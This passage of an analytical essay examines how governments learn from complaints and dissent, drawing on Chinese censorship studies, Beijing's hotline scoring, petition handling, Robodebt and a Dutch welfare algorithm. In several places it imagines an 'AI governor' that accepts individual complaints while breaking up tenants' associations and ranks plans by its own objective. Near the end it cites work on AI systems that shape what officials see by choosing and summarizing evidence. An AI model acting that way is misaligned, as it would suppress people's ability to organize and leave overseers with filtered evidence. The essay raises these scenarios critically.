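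The draft gives examples from China. In 2000 the newspaper *Southern Weekend* reported that villagers in Henan province had caught HIV through unsafe blood collection, and in 2007 a television journalist exposed slavery at brick kilns in Shanxi. Propaganda officials often allowed such reporting for a while, then stopped it. Journalists had a rule that they could expose low-level officials ("swat flies") but not senior ones ("beat tigers"). Lorentzen thinks it unlikely that this pattern arose because brave reporters published before slow censors noticed. The propaganda department could dismiss journalists without giving a formal reason, so reporters could not protect themselves by pointing out that nobody had yet banned the subject.

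### What Chinese censors removed

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, studied what Chinese censors deleted from social media by downloading posts before the censors removed them. In the first half of 2011, their software collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites and repeatedly checked which had disappeared. There was enough time to save the posts because the censors worked largely by hand and made most of their deletions within a day. The researchers collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, ranging from a popular video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and analysed a random sample of about 127,000.

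Censors removed about 13 per cent of posts overall. To learn what prompted the removals, the researchers identified 87 bursts of posting and the event behind each. When the event involved protests, crowds or people who had organized protests before, the share of posts removed was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst than at other times. During bursts about government policy or ordinary news, it was slightly lower than usual.

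Whether a post attacked or supported the government made no measurable difference to whether censors removed it. For three events connected with protest, they removed about 80 per cent of both kinds of post. For three policy topics, including the one-child policy, they removed about 10 per cent of both. Censors left up a post claiming that the officials of a named city all had mistresses. They deleted a post about a bombing by an angry homeowner, even though it defended the government's record on compensating people whose homes it had demolished. They also deleted rumours that iodized salt protected people from radiation, which had sent crowds rushing to the shops after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The main exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they removed all the time.

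Many sites also used software that held back posts before anyone could see them, and the 2013 study could not count these. In *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) wrote 1,200 posts of their own and submitted them to 100 sites between April and July 2013. They chose at random which accounts would write about protests and which would praise or attack the government. Posts about protests and similar events were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other news, and criticizing the government again made no clear difference. The software held back 40 per cent of the posts, but it matched keywords so crudely that it caught slightly more posts supporting the government than opposing it.

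The experiment makes it hard to argue that the pattern was an accident of which posts the researchers saw, but it couldn't measure what people were too frightened to write. King and colleagues say that threats, arrests and the resulting self-censorship are probably the most important things they missed. The results are also from 2011 and 2013, and Xi Jinping's government has tightened its control of social media since then.

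Later researchers have questioned the 2013 article's conclusion that censors tolerate criticism. Gueorguiev and Malesky's *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019) draws attention to consultations, in which the government asks the public to comment on its policies. A critical post may survive because it answers an official invitation, so it is weak evidence of how censors treat unsolicited criticism. *Dilemma of Criticism* (2018) distinguishes complaints about the government's performance from attacks on the Party's right to rule, and proposes that censors treat them differently. King and colleagues did find surviving posts that accused the Party of breaking its promise of democracy, so censors cannot have applied this distinction without exception in 2011. Still, their finding is safest when limited to complaints about policies and local officials.

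### Dissent as information and dissent as power

The censorship studies suggest that a ruler wants the information in dissent, because a complaint about a corrupt mayor lets him replace the mayor, but fears that people who share a complaint will find one another and act together. King and colleagues describe people under the Chinese system as "individually free but collectively in chains," meaning that they can criticize the government but not organize.

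This is a much narrower protection than Popper had in mind, because people who cannot organize have little chance of dismissing their ruler. The ruler may still fix the problems they complain about when it suits him. But if a complaint concerns something he wants to keep, as Peng's did, the person who made it has no recourse.

A ruler who prevents people from organizing also loses information, because people sometimes have to act together to find out what is wrong. In 2011 Chinese censors removed posts about children with lead poisoning near a battery factory in Jiangsu province. According to the posts, hospitals had refused to release the results of the children's lead tests. Villagers gathered at the factory to demand answers. A parent alone might have known only that a child was ill. The families had a case against the factory because they compared their children. A government that let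 parents write private letters but stopped them from meeting might have received many letters about sick children but none that mentioned lead.

An AI governor could make the same bargain with the tenants who lose rent support when they miss an appointment. It could accept private complaints from each tenant, open the office in the evenings in response, and break up any tenants' association that formed. The tenants would be better off as long as the governor's aims happened to agree with theirs.

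### Surveillance and polls in place of voice

A ruler who wants the information criticism provides, but doesn't want to give critics power, could try to learn what people think without letting them tell one another. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) notes that this is why authoritarian governments quietly run opinion polls that only officials see. ChinaFile's *Elections?* examines about 1,400 notices, published between 2016 and early 2022, in which Chinese government offices sought contractors to run polls. For one survey about drugs, pollsters telephoned more than 200,000 people. Local governments also run complaint hotlines.

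There is a serious case that a government could learn more from its records than from its critics. People who write letters and join parties are not typical of the population, and an opposition listens most to the voters it hopes to win. Records cover everyone, including tenants who lose their rent support and never complain. Pierre Landry, an expert on survey research, told ChinaFile that a government with data on a billion people may not need surveys, which are slow and expensive and often answered untruthfully. An AI system could read all of those records and, unlike an official, would have no career to protect by reporting good news.

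That last advantage matters because officials have often undermined the polls. ChinaFile describes a questionnaire in Chongqing on which most questions offered two favourable answers, such as "good" and "relatively good," and only one unfavourable one. A Chinese researcher who reviewed 99 local polls found that most of those about specific policies took place after officials had settled the policy. Before the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the pollster Yang Guansan warned China's leaders that his surveys pointed to unrest. The government later jailed him for allegedly inciting it.

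Even if an autocrat removed dishonest officials, people would still misstate their views. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for cases where social or political pressure leads people to express views they don't hold. They do this in polls as well as in public if they suspect that someone is recording what they say.

China's "zero-Covid" policy of lockdowns and mass testing shows how hard this makes polls to interpret. CSIS's *Governance by Data* describes surveys by Dataway, a company that polls for the Chinese government and private clients. In April 2022, 68.4 per cent of its respondents were satisfied with the policy. In August, Covid control received the highest satisfaction score of all the public services in another Dataway survey. Protests against the policy broke out across the country in late November, and in early December Dataway reported that 50.7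 per cent of respondents opposed it. Many people may have changed their minds that autumn, or they may have disliked the policy for months and been willing to admit it only after others had protested. A ruler deciding in August whether to change course needed to know which was true, but the published figures are consistent with both.

Falsification is a smaller problem for records of what people do than for records of what they say. A family can tell a pollster that food is affordable, but its shopping records will still show that it has stopped buying meat. Surveillance is therefore a better substitute for open criticism when a governor wants to know about hardship than when it wants to know what people think of its policies. But people also change their behaviour if they believe the governor will use it against them.

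AI systems that learn from censored speech have a related weakness. Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested AI on Chinese censorship data and found that it became less accurate at deciding what to censor as earlier censorship and repression increased (his summary is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, 2023). People who expect punishment avoid sensitive subjects or write about them in code, so the system has fewer honest examples to learn from. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, and he argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more computing power or data will not solve it.

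The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, suggests that authoritarian governments could get around this by training their systems on posts from X or Facebook, where people write more freely. Language models have also improved a lot since Yang's experiment, and a current one should be much better at recognizing a coded joke. Better training data and better models would help a censor more than a governor trying to correct its mistakes. A system can learn from foreign posts how people complain in general, but it can't learn that a particular clinic in Henan is reusing needles if everyone who knows is afraid to say so.

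An opposition provides a rival plan that somebody has worked out and is prepared to defend. The governor would lack this even if perfect surveillance showed it exactly how unhappy everyone was. Dataway's December survey found that 54.4 per cent of respondents wanted the government to loosen its Covid rules and give more weight to the economy. It did not settle which rules should go first, or how hospitals would cope with the infections that followed. An AI governor could draft a hundred such plans in a minute, but it would rank them by its own objective. People who thought the objective was wrong would need to put forward their own plan and find supporters, which a ruler who allows criticism only as information forbids.

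## Complaints as a performance measure in China

Beijing's city government, unlike Popper's benevolent dictator, receives many complaints. According to an opinion article on CGTN (2026), China's international state broadcaster, the city's 12345 telephone hotline handled about 25 million requests and complaints in 2025, more than one per resident. The hotline eases the dictator's dilemma, since a resident who reports a blocked drain tells the city's leaders something that the official in charge of drains might prefer to hide. The leaders also use the complaints to rank officials, so an official whose career depends on the ranking benefits from a better score whether or not the problem has been fixed.

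### From a phone call to a ranking

Chinese cities began opening hotlines to the mayor's office in the 1980s, and in 1999 a national ministry chose 12345 as the standard number. People call it to ask how to claim a benefit, report a pothole or complain about building work next door. The operators cannot solve these problems themselves. Operators whom a researcher interviewed in two northern cities between 2015 and 2017 saw themselves as a "bridge" to the departments that could, according to Sixth Tone's *When China's Fix-Everything Hotline Breaks Down*.

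*From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) describes how Beijing has handled complaints to its hotline since a 2019 reform. Software reads each complaint and assigns it to a street office, the lowest level of city government, and to any bureaus whose help the office needs. They have seven days to deal with most problems. The hotline then contacts callers to ask about the result. The city scores each office on "three rates", which are the shares of complaints that officials responded to, that they resolved, and that left the caller satisfied.

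Every month the city ranks its bureaus and street offices on internal platforms, with an honour list for the best and a "shame roll" for the worst. CGTN reports that the figures also change daily and weekly, and that those at the bottom face strong pressure to catch up. District leaders review the scores in weekly meetings. One bureau chief told Li and colleagues that appearing on the shame roll was "a political failure", because the Party now treated residents' satisfaction as a measure of officials' loyalty.

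### What improved in Beijing

Before the reform, an office that ignored a complaint ran little risk. In 2017 a resident called the hotline repeatedly for two weeks about a blocked storm drain. A city bureau and the local office each said the drain was the other's job, and nobody cleared it until she posted the story on social media. One official later told Li and colleagues that "the best way was to prove it wasn't your job".

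Beijing now makes the offices that handle a complaint share responsibility for it. In June 2019, a resident reported an illegal building going up in a narrow alley, where it blocked the light and created a fire risk. Within minutes, software sent the complaint to the street office and two district bureaus. If any of them failed to do its part, all three would lose marks. The scores also gave street offices leverage over more powerful bureaus. At a meeting in 2021, a street office director put the live figures on a screen and told a bureau chief, in front of the district's leaders, that the bureau's late inspection report was lowering the street office's score.

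Some offices began to look for problems before anyone complained. One district inspected air-conditioner drains in June to reduce complaints in July. The city also learned from complaints what many residents lacked. A retired teacher called because she could not find a nearby care home for her mother-in-law, and other residents reported similar trouble. The city then set up more than 1,000 local eldercare stations, according to Beijing Forum on SRPC's *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance* (2024), a report from a conference about the reform. This is the kind of redress Popper hoped for, and it reached many more people than had complained.

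The conference report also gives the best-known figures, which come from Shen Binhua, director of the city bureau responsible for the hotline. Since 2019 the share of complaints resolved has risen from 53 to 97 per cent, and the share of callers satisfied from 65 to 97.3 per cent. The same bureau produced the hotline's annual data report for 2023. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025) gives 96.7 per cent resolved and 97 per cent satisfied for 2024. Li and colleagues add that the average complaint took fewer than 5 days to resolve by the end of 2022, down from more than 20.

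A bureau that runs a scoring system has an interest in showing that the system works, and there are few outside checks. Li and colleagues watched the reform from inside for years, but they rely on the city's figures, and the 42 people they list as interviewees were all officials or hotline staff. Li Wenzhao, the lead author, also praised the reform at the conference.

The examples make it likely that Beijing fixes many more everyday problems than it did in 2018, but how many more is much less certain. The resolution rate would also rise if more people called with easy questions, or if callers became more willing to say their problem was solved when the hotline called them back. An independent team could check by inspecting a random sample of the drains and potholes that the city counts as fixed.

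The system also works badly when the policy is at fault. In autumn 2022, during the "zero-Covid" restrictions, people flooded the hotline with complaints about lockdowns and access to medical care. Street offices can deal with local problems such as blocked drains, but they had no power to end a lockdown. Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, in *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system*, conclude that Beijing's system puts more pressure on front-line staff and creates "responsibility without accountability for the central government". Callers' dissatisfaction lowers the scores of the officials who carry out a policy, while the leaders who chose it are not scored.

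### Replies and solutions in one district

China also has a separate, older petition system, in which people take grievances to a government petition office. Since 2014 the central government has required these offices to accept petitions online. *Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, 2025) studied online petitions in a district of 1.12 million people in a large, unnamed city. Its results cannot confirm or refute Beijing's figures, because petition offices handle different complaints and collect ratings differently. But it examined what officials did about each petition, which Beijing's percentages do not show.

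The researchers sorted 861 petitions that the district published on its website between 2022 and 2024. Anyone who visits the website can rate the handling of a petition from 0 to 100. The researchers also interviewed 28 petition officials, 22 petitioners and 14 court staff, judicial officials and academics.

| What officials did | Petitions | Share of total | Petitions with a rating | Satisfaction |
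|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 269 | 31.2% | 95 | 92.1% |
| Took some action, but did not necessarily solve it | 325 | 37.8% | 166 | 62.3% |
| Only replied | 267 | 31.0% | 148 | 31.3% |

People's ratings showed that they were satisfied when officials solved a problem and dissatisfied when officials only replied, so a governor that read the ratings honestly could learn a lot from them. But it would have to allow for who gives ratings. Only 409 of the petitions had one, and people rated 55 per cent of the petitions that got only a reply, compared with 35 per cent of those that officials resolved.

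Even the 31.2 per cent figure overstates how often officials resolved complaints, because it includes simple questions. One petitioner asked how to get health insurance for a newborn baby, and an official explained the procedure. About 100 of the 269 resolved petitions were of this type. Officials resolved 169 of the other 745 petitions, or 23 per cent.

The district itself reported an annual completion rate of 91 per cent, although officials had resolved only 32.4 per cent of the environmental complaints, the largest group in the sample. An official in the petition office explained that a case counts as complete once staff have followed the procedure and told the petitioner the outcome. If the office had no money or no legal basis to act, he said, it would still reply, but "perfunctorily".

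Some replies were unrelated to the complaint. When residents asked the district to dismantle chemical plants whose toxic gases were harming their health, it answered that a rural housing project was on hold and encouraged villagers to renovate their homes. Officials did inspect the house of a Mr Ruan, who had complained of cracked walls and a leak after a nearby factory moved. They then told him to go to court, although courts may refuse such cases and petitioners seldom win them.

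Hu and colleagues call this *mechanical responsiveness*. Officials process complaints to show their superiors that they are obedient and in control, and helping the petitioner comes second. The petition office has little choice, because it cannot order other departments to act. But it can reply on time, and its staff face punishment if they don't.

Beijing's hotline records show a similar tendency just before the 2019 reform. Zhao and Meng (2021) analysed about 1.7 million calls from 2018 and 281,000 follow-up calls the government made to residents. They found that street offices and townships leaned towards procedural responses, while the district governments above them leaned towards substantive ones. The lowest offices have the least money and authority, so they have the most to gain from a measure that counts replying to a complaint as resolving it.

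### What the scores left out

The published petitions probably make the district look better than it was. The national petition authority required it to publish at least 30 per cent of its petitions each year, but officials chose which ones. One official said they considered whether a case might anger the public or encourage other petitioners. Disputes about relocation and unfinished housing hardly ever appeared. From January 2024 officials published far fewer petitions because publication no longer counted in their assessments.

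The district also has an app, modelled on food delivery, that lets residents "order" help with a complaint and rate the officials who handle it. Officials must reply within seven days. The online share of petitions rose from about 32 per cent in 2019 to almost 70 per cent in 2023, and the completion rate could reach 100 per cent. But the number of petitioners who took their complaints to a higher level of government also rose. Hu and colleagues see this as a sign that the local office was not solving the harder disputes. They don't say how large the increase was, and the app may also have drawn in people who would once have kept quiet.

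A petitioner who goes over an official's head tells higher leaders that the problem in a completed case is still unsolved. But the scoring discourages this, because petition officials lose marks for repeat petitions. An official can reduce repeat petitions by solving the problem the first time, or by convincing people that trying again is useless.

Fear of complaints can also make a helpful official less helpful. In June 2023 more than 30 construction workers petitioned about unpaid wages, and officials found that the site's owner owed money to over 130 workers. They treated the dispute as a serious collective conflict. The police told the owner to pay, and the petition office asked the workers to accept online mediation so that they would not petition in a crowd. The owner agreed to pay within ten days.

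One worker wanted his money in five. He shouted at Ms Fang, a receptionist about two months into the job, and reported her to the disciplinary authorities for her attitude. Her superiors held her responsible, and her manager used the case as a warning to the rest of the staff. She told the researchers she had learned that officials should not be too sympathetic towards petitioners but "cold and neutral". The workers won redress, but her superiors' handling of the complaint taught her to give the next petitioner less help.

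### Asking for a good rating

Officials who cannot solve a problem could still try to get a good rating. Liu Zexing, in a 2024 commentary in the newspaper *Zhejiang Fazhi Bao*, describes a scoring scheme in western China that gave them strong reason to do so. Each month the authorities ranked townships by response, resolution and satisfaction. They publicly criticized the bottom three, which then had to make a statement about it. Nearly 80 per cent of townships got full marks, so a single unhappy caller could put a township near the bottom. A township that satisfied 29 of its 30 callers would score 96.7 per cent and might still rank in the bottom three.

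Townships could not resolve many of the complaints. Callers reported ageing sewers that the township had no money to replace, or illegal buildings that it had no authority to demolish. Hotlines elsewhere had received requests to hold the university entrance exam again because a child had done badly, and to move an electricity pole that spoiled a home's feng shui. Liu writes that township officials could only stall and ask the complainant for a "satisfied" rating.

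The clearest cases of manipulation come from general opinion surveys, which were not limited to people who had complained. *Zhejiang Fazhi Bao* (2023) reports that one government office texted residents that answering "very satisfied" would encourage its staff. In one village, people received a sheet with 11 survey questions and the desired answers. Elsewhere, a notice offered 100 to 300 yuan to anyone who recorded themselves telling the pollster that they were satisfied and felt safe, and six officials were later punished over the faked results.

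These cases show that some officials will coach or pay people for a good score. They do not show that anyone forced a hotline caller to change a rating, or that Beijing reached 97 per cent in this way. Ma Liang, a professor at Peking University, told China City News (2026) that some callers, in turn, threaten local offices with bad ratings to get benefits they have no right to.

Ma thinks that scoring local officials on complaints creates a dilemma. Officials focus on the score and may neglect what people need, but if their superiors stop scoring them, they may neglect the hotline altogether, as Beijing's officials did in 2017. He would use ratings more to diagnose problems than to punish people, and would be wary of rankings. That would weaken the incentive to cheat, but also the pressure that got bureaus and street offices to cooperate.

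### Language models in the hotlines

Since early 2025 many cities have added language models to their hotlines, most often one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability*, a newsletter article by the pseudonymous writer Kueh, collects the cities' reports. In Kunshan the model helps staff file complaints and recommend responses, and processing times have fallen by 30 per cent. Liaoning province's hotline used to take ten minutes to send a complaint to the right department and now takes seconds. Other cities were slower to adopt the technology. Researchers who looked at 36 major cities found AI services on 14 of their hotline websites, and only 5 of those could file a complaint.

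Faster sorting helps when a complaint is stuck between two offices, but it would not have closed the chemical plants. In 2023, an official in the district Hu and colleagues studied complained that disputes about demolition, or about installing lifts in old buildings, needed many departments and residents to agree. "Even artificial intelligence cannot solve them!" she said. Models have improved much since then, but a better model cannot give a petition office a budget or authority over other departments.

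AI may be more useful for collecting the ratings. In 2024 Beijing tested a robot that calls residents back to ask about response, resolution and satisfaction, according to China Daily. People may answer it more frankly than they would a local official, who has an interest in the township's rating. It could also call everyone back, whereas Zhao and Meng's 2018 data had only about one follow-up for every six calls.

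If a language model wrote the replies, the ratings could become less informative. In Hu and colleagues' district, low ratings exposed the empty replies, probably in part because the replies were so bad. A language model would not have answered a complaint about toxic gas with advice on home renovation. It could have thanked the residents, quoted the emission rules and explained which office was investigating. Some residents might then have given the reply a good rating while the plants went on releasing gas. That would have narrowed the gap between 92 and 31 per cent, which let an outsider tell solutions from replies.

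China's central government has recognized some of the problems with scoring. In June 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025), which serves the cabinet, issued a guideline for the hotlines. It tells local governments not to set unrealistic targets, chase rankings for their own sake, or pass specialized departments' work to the lowest offices. It also encourages them to use large AI models to answer questions, fill in forms, call people back and analyse complaints.

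Numerical targets remain. In November 2025, Henan province's draft rules for carrying out the guideline called for hotlines to answer at least 95 per cent of calls and respond to 100 per cent of online requests. The first target is sensible because a complaint is lost if nobody answers the call. Officials could meet the second with the kind of reply the residents near the chemical plants received.

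Under the guideline, governments should also act early on complaints that show signs of risk. "Risk" can mean danger to the caller or danger to public order. The Sixth Tone researcher visited a city whose hotline had a special team for calls that might threaten the social order. An operator there recalled that her first caller was threatening suicide over unpaid wages. A model that flagged calls like this could save lives. But if it flagged complaints likely to draw a crowd, it would direct help to people who can organize, like the construction workers, and might overlook people who are worse off but isolated.

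In July 2026 two scholars at the Central Party School, which trains Chinese officials, reported that most published scoring schemes still gave heavy weight to closing cases on time and satisfying callers, and little or none to whether similar complaints became rarer (Gu Ping'an and Zhang Chaoben 2026). They want more credit for prevention and cite Anyang, a city in Henan where the Party secretary leads a monthly meeting about one common type of complaint. After 12 meetings, daily complaints about the chosen problems had fallen by more than 30 per cent.

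Preventing problems is a better aim than replying quickly, but a fall in complaints is a poor measure of prevention because officials can also reduce complaints by pacifying people. Gu and Zhang would reduce this risk by also giving officials credit for preventive work, such as finding hidden hazards. To learn what Anyang's 30 per cent fall means, someone would still have to ask people who used to ring the hotline why they stopped.

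## Australia's Robodebt, where objections were settled one by one

From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued hundreds of thousands of people for welfare payments they had supposedly received by mistake. When someone complained about a debt she had never owed, the welfare department often cancelled it, whereas a Chinese petition office could close a complaint with an empty reply. The department then kept using the method that had produced the debt. Government lawyers had warned against the scheme in 2014, and many kinds of critics later objected to it, but ministers gave up the method only in November 2019, after people had begun taking the government to court.

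### How averaging created false debts

In Australia, the benefit a person receives for a fortnight depends on what she earned in that fortnight. She reports her earnings to the welfare department, while her employer reports them to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains how Robodebt compared the two. A computer divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered. If the result was higher than she had reported, the department asked her to explain. If she did not answer, or her answer did not satisfy the department, it assumed it had overpaid her. It demanded the money back with a 10 per cent fee, and could deduct the debt from her benefits or tax refund.

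Suppose a fruit picker earns A$1,300 a fortnight for 10 fortnights and claims no benefit. For the other 16 fortnights she has no work, correctly reports no income, and receives the full benefit of A$560. In this invented example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. Her employer reports that she earned A$13,000 for the year, and the department averages this to A$500 a fortnight. On that income she would have been due only A$360, so the department concludes that it overpaid her by A$200 in each of the 16 fortnights. It demands A$3,200 plus a fee of A$320, although she owes nothing.

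The department had reason to expect such errors. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Before Robodebt, staff picked out the files most likely to contain an overpayment and often asked employers for details. The new scheme left recipients to find the payslips themselves, for jobs as far back as 2010. In a pilot, about 60 per cent of people did not respond when the department tried to contact them. Some had probably moved or misunderstood the letter, but under the scheme, silence counted as a failure to disprove the debt.

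Robodebt was a simple automated rule that divided one number by another and compared the result with a third. It did not learn or have an objective, but the people who ran it had a target, because the government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion. The case is therefore evidence about how an organization with a target treats objections to its automated decisions.

### Where the objections went

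The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law. In 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with that law, and officials there said the plan would need new legislation. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from its proposal. The version that went to cabinet ministers said there would be no change in how the department assessed income.

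Colleen Taylor, who checked debts for Human Services, told her superiors in 2016 that the process could not gather the information she needed to check them properly. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later found that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

By then the press was full of complaints. The minister, Alan Tudge, made the online system easier to use and restored a manual step before averaging, but he did not change averaging or the burden of proof. His government also responded by using information about individual recipients who had complained in the media, which the Commission called an abuse of Tudge's power. Other recipients could see what might happen if they spoke to a journalist. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging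 in 52 to 66 per cent of the debts it calculated.

Expert critics had little more effect. In 2017 the consultancy PwC had almost finished a critical report when Campbell decided that PwC should not deliver it. In August 2018 a private law firm sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. Social Services paid the bill but never asked for a final version, and more than a year later the scheme was still raising unlawful debts.

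The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice from him. It then sent the advice with a newer opinion that accepted averaging as a last resort, and falsely said that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to address the earlier concerns. His report included a letter from the head of Social Services asserting that the scheme was lawful, and both departments quoted the report to defend the scheme. In 2019 his successor drafted a section on the scheme's legality, but removed it after the new head of Human Services, Renée Leon, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain". The Ombudsman could have compelled the departments to produce documents, but the Commission found that successive Ombudsmen hesitated to use their powers.

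A Senate committee recommended in June 2017 that the government put the online system on hold. Like a parliamentary opposition, the committee could embarrass ministers but could not force them to suspend it.

### Conceding the case and keeping the rule

A person who disputed a debt could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to overturn it. The tribunal's first tier heard these appeals in private, usually without the department present, and did not publish its decisions. Kyrou, who headed the tribunal when he described its record, reports that between 2016 and 2022 the first tier questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted the method in about 114, so critics of averaging won nearly four times out of five.

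The clearest of these rulings came in March 2017 from Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. He had asked the department to address particular questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submission ignored two of his questions. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The department's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal, but the department did not apply his reasoning to other people or tell other tribunal members about it. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of internal reviews later admitted she had never read the ruling.

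An appeal would have taken the argument to the tribunal's second tier, which usually publishes its decisions. One of that official's colleagues had warned in an email that leaving such a ruling unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box", according to the Goulburn Post. Leaving it unchallenged had no such effect, because the public could not read the ruling. In May 2018 a departmental lawyer argued against pursuing an appeal in another case because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena", and Social Services dropped the appeal.

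The tribunal was also less independent than a court. In September 2017, the month of Carney's fifth ruling against the scheme, the cabinet refused to renew his appointment, according to ABC News (2023). The timing doesn't prove that his rulings were the reason, but a member who needs the government's approval for another term has a reason not to rule against it.

Cancelling the debt gave redress to a person who won her appeal. Her complaint was also evidence against the method, but the department left the method in place, and she no longer had a personal reason to fight it.

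A department can have a financial reason to settle objections one by one. Suppose it has 1,000 averaged debts of A$3,000 each, and one person challenges hers. Conceding costs A$3,000, while defending the method in public puts all A$3 million at risk. Even with a 99 per cent chance of winning, the department's expected loss is A$30,000, ten times the cost of conceding. A department that cared only about money would settle with anyone who might obtain a public ruling and keep collecting from everyone else. It would tend to collect from people with the fewest payslips and the least confidence, who were the least likely to challenge it.

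### What ended Robodebt

Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt on 4 February 2019. Five days later the department recalculated it, and the government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. But the case forced officials to ask government lawyers whether the government could win. The lawyers replied in March that Masterton had good prospects, and recommended asking a senior barrister, possibly the Solicitor-General, about the scheme as a whole. Human Services took five months to put the question to the Solicitor-General. He advised in September that averaging was unlawful, and Leon waited five weeks before telling the minister.

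On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. Eight days later the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that Deanna Amato's debt was invalid, in a case she had brought in June. A class action also began in November. It combined the claims of people whom the department had been able to deal with separately, so conceding one person's debt would no longer end the case.

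| Objection | Date | Time until averaging stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Social Services' internal legal advice | December 2014 | 4 years 11 months |
| Carney's first ruling against averaging | March 2017 | 2 years 8 months |
| Private law firm's draft advice | August 2018 | 1 year 3 months |
| Masterton's court case | February 2019 | 9 months |

Stopping the scheme in March 2017 would have spared everyone who received a demand in the following 32 months. Carney told ABC News that if the department had acted on his decisions, the scheme might have harmed only a few hundred people, but that estimate is too low, since the Ombudsman already knew in 2017 that it affected tens of thousands.

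The government settled the class action in November 2020, before a trial could examine what officials had known. That emerged only after a change of government. Labor had promised a Royal Commission while in opposition and set one up after winning the 2022 election. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme demanded documents 180 times, received more than 958,000 and questioned 115 witnesses. Its 2023 report contained evidence that the claimants' first settlement had not taken into account, and they appealed.

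Human Services could ignore its own staff, leave advice in draft, and keep the tribunal's rulings out of view by not appealing. The critics who got results were the ones it couldn't control in these ways: a claimant who refused to withdraw, a federal judge, and an opposition that might win an election. But the courts couldn't act until somebody brought a case, and four years passed before anyone did. Many of the people in debt couldn't have afforded a lawyer, and it was easier for each of them to escape their own debt than to sue.

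The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia’s Robodebt scheme* reports that the government collected A$746 million from 381,000 of them and later refunded it. The Conversation puts the refunds at A$751 million. The government cancelled the debts it had not yet collected. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

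On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement of A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The New Daily (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out to an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia expects most fixed payments to arrive by March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The Commission estimated that by 2022 Robodebt had cost A$971 million and brought in only A$406 million.

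### Finding the pattern in single complaints

A complaint about an automated rule can reveal more than a complaint about a human official. A caseworker's mistake in calculating the fruit picker's benefit may affect nobody else, but a rule that makes the same mistake has probably made it for everyone with similar earnings. Someone with access to the files can search for those cases.

Sometimes no single complaint is conclusive. Suppose 100 clerks each settle three complaints a month. A clerk who sees two from seasonal workers may not notice a pattern. If somebody combines all 300 and finds that 200 come from seasonal workers, who make up a tenth of recipients, the rule is worth investigating. The complaints wouldn't show how often the rule is wrong, because people with good evidence are more likely to complain.

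In Robodebt, nobody had the job of doing this with the tribunal's decisions. The Commission recommended that the department bring important rulings to senior officials' attention and that the tribunal publish them. Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal's president must publish significant decisions and report systemic problems to ministers. The tribunal can also order a department to attend a hearing, and it can send a case that raises a general issue to a senior panel.

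Kyrou is confident that these changes would stop another Robodebt, although he was judging reforms to his own institution. He acknowledges that a department could still avoid the panel's ruling by settling. In that case, he says, the president could refer the issue to a separate council, which can investigate and have its report put before parliament. This is the most useful of the reforms, because the inquiry could continue after the complainant had settled.

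Publishing information about an algorithm is not enough, as a current Dutch system shows. Caseworkers in one municipality use Avola, software that applies fixed legal rules, to help decide who qualifies for welfare. The city describes the software in a public register and explains how to complain. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with eight people from the municipality, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices to map how the system works in practice. They identified hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including people being unable to contest a wrong decision.

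Eight people are enough to point out a hazard but too few to establish how common it is. Still, if officials handled complaints about Avola one at a time and nobody compared them, a faulty rule could stay in place even after many complaints had succeeded. The city's ombudsmen are well placed to compare them, because they report to the city council and the municipality has to cooperate with their investigations.

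### Recording dissent and refusing orders

The title of Niu's *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) refers to imperial China, where emperors had the final say but officials chose and summarized what the emperors read. Niu argues that AI systems that rank evidence and draft decisions could gain similar power. The paper therefore proposes that organizations routinely record what evidence a decision-maker saw, what the system left out, and what happened when somebody dissented or asked for a check.

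Niu also finds that countries with more capable and more digital governments tended to have fewer publicly recorded AI failures between 2016 and 2024. Niu attributes this to governments handling more failures internally, out of public view, but these governments might also have had fewer failures. Robodebt is better evidence of concealment because the Commission obtained the emails.
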